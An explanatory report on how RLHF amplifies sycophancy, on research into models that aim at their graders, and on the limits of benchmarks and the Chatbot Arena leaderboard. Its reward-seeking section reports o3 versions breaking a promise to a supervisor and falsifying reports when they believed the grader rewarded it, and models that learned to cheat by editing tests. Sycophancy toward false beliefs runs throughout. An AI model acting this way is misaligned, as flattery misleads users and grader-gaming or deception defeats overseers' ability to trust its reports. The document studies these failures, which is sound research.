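A weak preference in the data can still produce a strong habit. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, starting from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. (They use β for the inverse of the weight in this report, so the formulas here are converted.) Let g be 1 for answers that have some trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 for all others. The trait's share among the new policy's answers is

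E[g · e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)]

with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the original share, E[g], gives the change:

change in share = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

The trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(r/β) across the reference model's answers. When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so its direction depends only on whether answers with the trait have a higher average reward than answers without it. Agreeing answers could score higher because they are warmer or hedge less, even if the reward model has learned nothing about agreement itself.

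Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher than corrections. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.5 difference in score means labellers choose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time.

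| β | Factor by which the odds of agreement grow | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

The largest preference that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature was slight, but even a preference of that size could have a visible effect. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time instead of 50%, its reward is 0.24 higher, and with β = 0.25 the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 53%. But if the reference model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little agreement to amplify, so a model with high confidence in the correct facts is fairly safe.

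Average scores can mislead when β is small, because the few highest-scoring answers then dominate the weights e^(r/β). Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. With β = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 49%. With β = 0.2, it drops to 0.2%, because the policy then produces mostly the rare corrections that score 3. Sycophantic answers can gain in the same way if a few very persuasive ones score highest.

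Shapira and colleagues also traced agreeing answers' higher reward to the labels. This reward advantage depends on the average log-odds with which labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, so winning most comparisons is not enough. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth loses 99% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since people who hold a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it.

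### Does the theory predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with several public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

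They then applied best-of-n to an SFT model. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and optimising against a typical reward model can make an assistant more honest on most of them. In their tests, however, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model.

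Results from a real assistant were similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But two of the three increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

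A similar bias can enter without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but one rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric, and on a matching rubric that favoured the opposite value.

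| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement from rubrics that stress the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

After 1,000 steps, the rubric that stressed the value had produced more inappropriate agreement than the opposite rubric for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing. The effect was modest, even though these values were picked to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the rubric that stressed the value produced more inappropriate agreement for some values and less for others.

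### Remedies and their measured effects

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

λ = β · ln( average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers / average among corrections )

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with β = 0.25, the ratio is e², so λ is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. This penalty exactly cancels the lead and brings the share of agreeing answers back to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, so it should lose as little as possible of what training achieved. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already present in the reference model.

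The researchers have not tried the penalty in training. They point to a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Agreement is hard to detect reliably. Users often only imply what they believe, answers can endorse a claim by omission, and someone has to know that the belief is false. A detector is also another proxy, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes.

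Sharma and colleagues tried an easier option, adding a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's promise to comply, to the start of every conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Best-of-n sampling with this version gave somewhat less sycophantic answers than with the original, but a perfect judge, which would choose a truthful answer whenever there was one, would have done much better. When a model prompted to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model's top-scoring answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. The perfect judge would have cut this to about 25%.

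Rewriting rubrics seems to have only a small effect. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a neutral judge led to inappropriate agreement on 37.9% of test prompts, and rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value lowered this to 36.9%. They also suggest recruiting more representative annotators and reweighting the finished comparisons before training, so that the data do not favour agreement most where the user needs correcting, but they have not measured the benefit. On their test, 14 well-known models had rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 47.9%, so some developers have evidently found ways to make this behaviour rare, at least on single questions with no background about the user. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average.

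Researchers have tried to reduce overoptimisation in general by making the reward harder to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists methods that lower the reward when the reward model is uncertain, retrain it on the kinds of answer that fool it, or merge several models into one. Using a group of reward models also helps, since an answer is less likely to fool all of them. But the models may make the same mistakes, and a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others states in its title that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the usual safeguards also suppress real improvements.

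### Models that aim at their grader

A model can become sycophantic without knowing that a reward model exists, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

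Reward-seeking is hard to detect because most of the time the grader rewards what the developers want, and both kinds of model then behave identically. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

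grader gap = (how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it) − (how often it does so when the other party prefers it)

If the first figure is 80% and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points and the model mostly sides with the grader. The gap would be negative if the model mostly sided with the other party. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how a model behaves, so the model cannot simply copy behaviour from them.

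The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

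The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it can only finish the task by using that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
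|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and the same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports. The late version kept its promise when it expected honesty to score well, so a good result on an honesty test would be weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody was grading it.

Two further checks suggest that the method measures what it should. Models that the team trained to please users, the grader or leadership mostly showed the largest gap in favour of the party they were trained to please. However, the one trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, learning to cheat raised the average gap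 from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Even so, the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways.

These results are only indirect evidence about preference rewards. The run trained o3 for capabilities, and the invented documents described graders for coding and similar tasks, where cues such as unit tests make it fairly obvious what earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most alert to what is rewarded in conversation, but they did not test such a model. Marks, Treutlein and others (2025) provide somewhat closer evidence. They used invented documents to teach models what reward models supposedly prefer, and found that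 the models then behaved accordingly.

The remedy depends on why a model agrees with users. Training it on comparisons that favour correcting users should weaken agreement that comes from habit. But if the model agrees because it expects approval, the same training may teach it only that this grader rewards corrections, and it could go back to flattery wherever it expects a different grader. Developers could test this by teaching one copy of a chat model that its grader rewards agreement and another that its grader rewards correction, then comparing the two. In a LessWrong discussion, *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the method could be used to study sycophancy, but said they had not explored such uses much.

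## Why standard benchmarks miss what users prefer

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 by a wide margin, although the InstructGPT model scored slightly lower on several standard benchmarks. Researchers built many of these benchmarks to test base models, and the usual way of scoring them leaves out much of what tuning changes.

### How multiple-choice scoring works

The best-known example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options. The prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five example questions with their answers, the new question, and "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every possible next token,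 but the software compares only those for A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

Suppose the correct option is B, and the model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.04, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. The other 0.80 is spread over tokens that begin other text. The model's answer counts as correct because B is the most likely of the four letters, although the model would write "B" only one time in ten. Text after the letter doesn't affect the score either, so a model that would go on to make up more exam questions scores the same as one that would stop.

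The worked examples also help by giving a base model a pattern to continue. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with them and about 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 25%.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure the knowledge models acquire in pretraining, and they made it multiple choice because free text is hard to grade. It serves that purpose, but a high score is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a user. Even as a measure of knowledge, its scores need careful interpretation, because MMLU places few restrictions on the prompt. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) warns that this makes scores from different models hard to compare.

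### Knowledge and conversation come apart

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used both kinds of question to test base models and assistants built on them. The base models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA. The assistants were Alpaca, trained on 52,000 instructions with short answers, and Vicuna, trained on up to 125,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. For the smallest Vicuna dataset, the team took conversations with GPT-4, sorted them into 3,000 groups by similarity, and kept one from each group. The last column gives the average score out of 10 that GPT-4 assigned on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up.

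| Model | Tuning data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 35.2 | 22 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 47.0 | 26 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca 7B | Short instructions | 40.1 | 26 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca 13B | Short instructions | 48.1 | 30 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3,000 conversations | 37.3 | 32 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna 7B | All conversations, first turn only | 44.1 | 30 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna 7B | All conversations | 47.1 | 32 | 6.00 |
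| Vicuna 13B | All conversations | 52.1 | 35 | 6.39 |

LLaMA 13B beat the Vicuna model tuned on 3,000 conversations by almost 10 points on MMLU, but its MT-Bench score was less than half as high. Nearly doubling the size of the base model raised its MMLU score by 12 points but did not improve its MT-Bench score.

Tuning can raise MMLU scores too. Training Vicuna 7B on all the conversations instead of 3,000 raised its MMLU score from 37.3 to 47.1 but hardly changed its MT-Bench score. The kind of data also mattered. Alpaca's dataset was about the same size as the 3,000 conversations (4.4 and 4.8 million tokens), yet Alpaca 7B did better on MMLU and much worse on MT-Bench than the Vicuna 7B trained on those conversations.

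GPT-4 may have favoured the model tuned on 3,000 conversations because GPT-4 had written the assistant's side of them. Such a bias probably does not explain the whole gap between base models and assistants. Human judges compared MT-Bench answers from LLaMA 13B, Alpaca 13B, Vicuna 13B and three commercial assistants, and their win rates were close to GPT-4's. Some of the gap may also come from prompting. Lin and colleagues later showed that three well-chosen example answers in the prompt can make a base model's replies score far better.

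An example from the same paper shows how the gap arises. Zheng and colleagues gave LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B an MMLU question about what happens if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. Both models correctly answered that the money supply will increase. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA's first example was "increasing the money supply." Its second added lowering the discount rate, and its third repeated the second with "increasing the money supply" again at the end. Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

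Most people would prefer Vicuna's answer, but it mistakenly claims that mortgage and car loan rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Such purchases normally push interest rates down. GPT-4, as the judge, called the answer accurate, missing an error of the kind that MMLU is designed to catch. The follow-up question did, however, reveal a failure that MMLU had not detected.

### What customers ask for

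Multiple-choice questions are also very different from most requests. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers sort customers' prompts by type. Generation, such as writing a story about a bear who befriends a seal, made up 45.6%, and brainstorming another 11.2%. Classification and question answering, which standard benchmarks mainly test, made up about 18%. The rest included chat, rewriting and summaries. The prompts came from customers of an early OpenAI service, so the proportions may be different for today's assistants.

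The team also tested whether training on benchmark-style tasks produces a good assistant. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which combine existing language tasks with written instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (±4 points). Against the SFT model, which had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%.

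Ouyang and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks miss what users prefer because public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade and have less varied inputs than what real users type. InstructGPT had the advantage of training on prompts from the same service that supplied the test prompts. But this supports their point, since the FLAN and T0 models were trained on far more data of the wrong kind.

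Such data can still help on benchmarks. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, while a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size scored 43.9%.

### Many good answers, one reference

Before language models could act as judges, researchers often graded free text by counting the words it shared with a reference answer. BLEU, designed for translation, measures how many of the answer's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. ROUGE, designed for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. This works acceptably when good answers are similar, as translations of the same sentence usually are.

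Scoring a reply by the words it shares with a reference answer fails when good answers use different words. Suppose a user asks how to regain enthusiasm for their career, and the reference answer is "Ask your manager for a new project." The reply "Find a mentor outside your company" is just as good, but shares only "a" and "your" with the reference. The unhelpful reply "Ask your manager for a new stapler" shares six of its seven words. Adding more references would help a little, but no list could cover every good response to an open-ended request, such as one for a story about a bear and a seal. Zheng and colleagues therefore consider such measures ineffective for open-ended questions.

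Multiple-choice benchmarks can be graded reliably because each question has only one right answer. But they don't measure what a user would notice in a longer reply, such as whether it is clear, suits the reader and is a sensible length.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed much more, but some of this was probably chance, since a score of around 74% on a 50-question exam has a standard error of about 6 points.

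OpenAI did not compare the two versions on the written parts of the exams, because its way of collecting written answers was likely to favour a model that follows instructions. Excluding those parts makes sense for a test of knowledge, but they are the parts most like a user's request. For the multiple-choice questions, the prompt included worked examples with explanations. The model then wrote its own explanation, and OpenAI took the answer letter from it. The base model could therefore copy the format of the examples without having to follow instructions.

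RLHF changed GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. The base model was well calibrated, so options it gave an 80% probability were correct about 80% of the time. After RLHF, its probabilities matched how often it was right less closely. If tuning raised the probability of every top choice from 60% to 95%, accuracy on a test scored like MMLU would stay the same, because only the highest-ranked option counts. But a developer who used the probabilities to decide which answers a person should check would notice the difference.

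Users see what a model does without special prompting, and tuning changed the substance of that behaviour as well as its style. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to record specific faults as well as overall preferences. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits more often, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. These were good reasons to prefer InstructGPT, and they had little to do with how much factual knowledge it had.

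### When benchmarks do predict preferences

Benchmarks can predict preferences well when the models differ mainly in size. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of four Llama 2 Chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against 160 benchmark scores. To produce the ratings, more than 2,000 paid annotators compared the models' answers with GPT-3.5's in over 13,000 conversations. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. The main exceptions were safety and prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. Benchmark scores had little correlation with ratings for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, or for open question answering.

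This is consistent with the results from LLaMA and Vicuna. All four models had been through SFT and RLHF, so the study could not show whether benchmark scores reflect the change from a base model to an assistant. Larger models also tend to do better at almost everything, and with only four models, any two measures that rise steadily with size will correlate strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their predictions may not carry over to other models.

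*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found weaker correlations among eight leading models from different developers. HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks, had a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking by public vote. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.94.

Their comparison of training stages is more informative. They measured what DPO added to versions of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT on three different datasets. The first three score columns combine 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, and the last gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the responses.

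| SFT data | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score in two of the three cases, while world knowledge fell slightly in all three. Feuer and colleagues attribute the gap more to the judges than to the benchmarks, because they found that judges put style ahead of accuracy and safety. If they are right, part of the gap reflects the judges' preference for style rather than a real improvement that benchmarks miss. But the faults that InstructGPT's labellers recorded show that benchmarks do miss some real improvement, at least in the step from a base model to an assistant.

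### Instructions that a program can check

MMLU also distinguishes strong models much less well than it once did. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% within three years of the benchmark's release. Newer tests are designed to measure an assistant's behaviour but are still graded automatically.

IFEval (2023) tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one to three constraints, such as a word limit, a required keyword or an answer in all capitals, and a short program checks each constraint. This measures something different from knowledge. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selecting smaller, better training sets raised scores for knowledge and answer quality but not for IFEval, where training on the full dataset worked best.

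IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, so developers can train for them directly. By 2025, some models with just 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did well on IFEval, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints.

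They then used the checking programs as the reward in reinforcement learning. They started from the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B and trained it on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The gain on IFBench shows that the model learned more than the constraints it practised. But the large drop on AlpacaEval suggests its answers became worse in other ways. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, the program checks only for repeated words, so a list of unrelated words would pass. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task, and they suggest adding a preference reward to balance the two.

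Other tests cover more of what users ask for, often at some cost in reliability. FollowBench adds constraints on content, style and situation, one level of difficulty at a time. Programs cannot check many of these constraints, so FollowBench uses a strong language model as the grader, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) explains. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFEval's constraints always apply to the whole answer. LIFT's own benchmark includes constraints on what the answer must contain and constraints that cover only part of it, such as a request for a short introduction but a detailed main section. An answer could still meet all these constraints and be dull, badly judged or wrong about something that no constraint mentions.

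### Conversations with more than one turn

Most benchmarks ask a complete question and grade one reply, but users often explain what they want bit by bit. MT-Bench adds a single follow-up to each question. One follow-up asks the model to rewrite its travel blog post about Hawaii so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Human judges favoured Claude and GPT-3.5 more strongly on the second turn than on the first, so even one follow-up helps separate stronger models from weaker ones. IFBench similarly includes a setting where the user asks the model to revise an earlier answer to meet a new constraint.

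*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) goes further by spreading a task's instructions over several turns. In simulated conversations on six kinds of task, 15 models performed 39% worse on average than when they received all the instructions at once. The researchers separated a model's aptitude, its performance in the best conversations, from its unreliability, the gap between its best and worst ones. Aptitude fell somewhat, but the drop came mostly from greater unreliability. The models often guessed at missing details, offered a final solution too early and then stuck to it.

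The size of the drop depends partly on how the simulated users behave. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that these users did not correct the model when it made a wrong assumption. When another model rewrote their messages to make their intentions clear, much of the lost performance returned. The models could therefore do the tasks but had misread what the user wanted. Real users may object to a wrong guess, rephrase the request or give up, and a simulation cannot show how often they do each.

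## Ranking assistants by human votes

Real users can judge assistants on their own requests, which no fixed set of questions can reproduce. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such judgements on a very large scale. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. AI companies widely cite its leaderboard.

### From votes to ratings

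On the site described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models, A and B, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena fits ratings to the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, as developers do when they train a reward model, except that each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single answer. The fit uses all the votes at once, so it can rank two models that never met if they faced some of the same opponents. Arena reports the scores on the scale of chess ratings. Leaving ties aside, the chance that A beats B is

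P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

| Lead in rating | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

Only the differences between ratings matter, as with a reward model's scores, so a rating of 1,400 does not by itself show whether a model's answers are good.

### What a rank can hide

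Suppose a new model wins half of 1,000 votes against opponents whose ratings are already well established. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about ±3 percentage points, or about ±22 rating points. Four times as many votes would halve the margin to about ±11 points. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model and usually collects more. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, mention public discussion of gaps of 5 to 20 points, which can be smaller than these margins.

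Arena originally dealt with this by letting models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. For example, suppose three models are rated 1,500, 1,490 and 1,480, each ±8. The first two intervals overlap, so both models rank first. The third model's interval overlaps the second's but lies below the first's, so it ranks second. In November 2025, Arena switched to giving every model its own rank, along with the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. The three models would now rank 1, 2 and 3, with ranges of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3.

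The intervals cover only chance variation in the votes, and they are valid only if the Bradley–Terry fit is fair to all models. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking methods in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. But new models have few votes, and retired ones get no more. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site adopted an improved weighting scheme in July 2025 that gives more weight to votes on rarer pairings. The change widened the intervals, so more models tied.

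### Whose votes, on what

Arena's voters choose to take part, and Bansal and Maini note that outsiders can't tell how old or how educated they are. In the data that Chiang and colleagues describe, 77% of conversations were in English and the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes concern a first answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) add in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that software developers are overrepresented among the users and that the site rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

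A single rating also averages over different tastes. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If programmers cast 60% of the votes, A wins 60% of comparisons and leads by 70 rating points. If they cast only 30% of the votes, A wins 45% and trails by 35 points, though neither model has changed. The mix of users does shift. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena publishes separate rankings for languages, coding and eight occupational fields, which help readers who know which one applies to them. An Expert ranking, added in November 2025, uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts.

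Voters also have to judge claims they may be unable or unwilling to check. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake tin was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer got this right. Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, report that votes agree well with expert raters. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, and neither result shows how often voters would change their minds after checking the facts.

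Voters' standards also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among returning voters, identified by a code derived from their network address, so stricter newcomers can't fully explain the increase. The trend remained after controls for language, topic and difficulty, though the data contain no prompt text.

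The better model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024. Comparisons therefore stayed much more consistent than judgments of whether an answer was acceptable. Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet in each of those months, people called both answers bad about a fifth of the time.

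### Style control

Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win votes. To separate this effect from the rest, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of the answers to the regression in August 2024. With length alone, the model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·z), where z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Here s is a model's Bradley–Terry score, before conversion to the chess scale, and γ measures how much voters favour length. Dividing by the total length makes the length difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

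Suppose γ is 0.5 and one model always writes three times as much as the other. Then z is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the log-odds, so the longer answers win 56% of the time even if the models are otherwise equal. An ordinary fit would put the wordier model 43 points ahead, while a fit with style control would rate the two models equally.

Length mattered far more than any formatting feature. When Li and colleagues controlled for both length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B moved into third.

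The correction could also remove credit a model deserves. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression can't isolate how much of the resulting advantage comes from length itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials. Other features may also affect votes, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone.

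Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes bring in longer conversations and harder prompts, but users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

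### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, puzzling users who did not find it that good. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that the Arena entry may have been a different version from the public one, "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the released version had no such tuning and so ranked lower.

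Singh and colleagues then showed how much testing companies could do before publishing a score. They sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta before the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Companies could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

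The highest of several scores is inflated on average, even if the models are identical. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look about 15 points better than it is. With 27 variants, the average inflation is about 20 points.

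To see this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score's interval was about ±21 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. But a company that could choose which score to publish would take the higher one.

### Unequal access to data

Every battle also gives a developer a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. A single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Such data can help a developer win future votes because users often repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

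To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They measured each version's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
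| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

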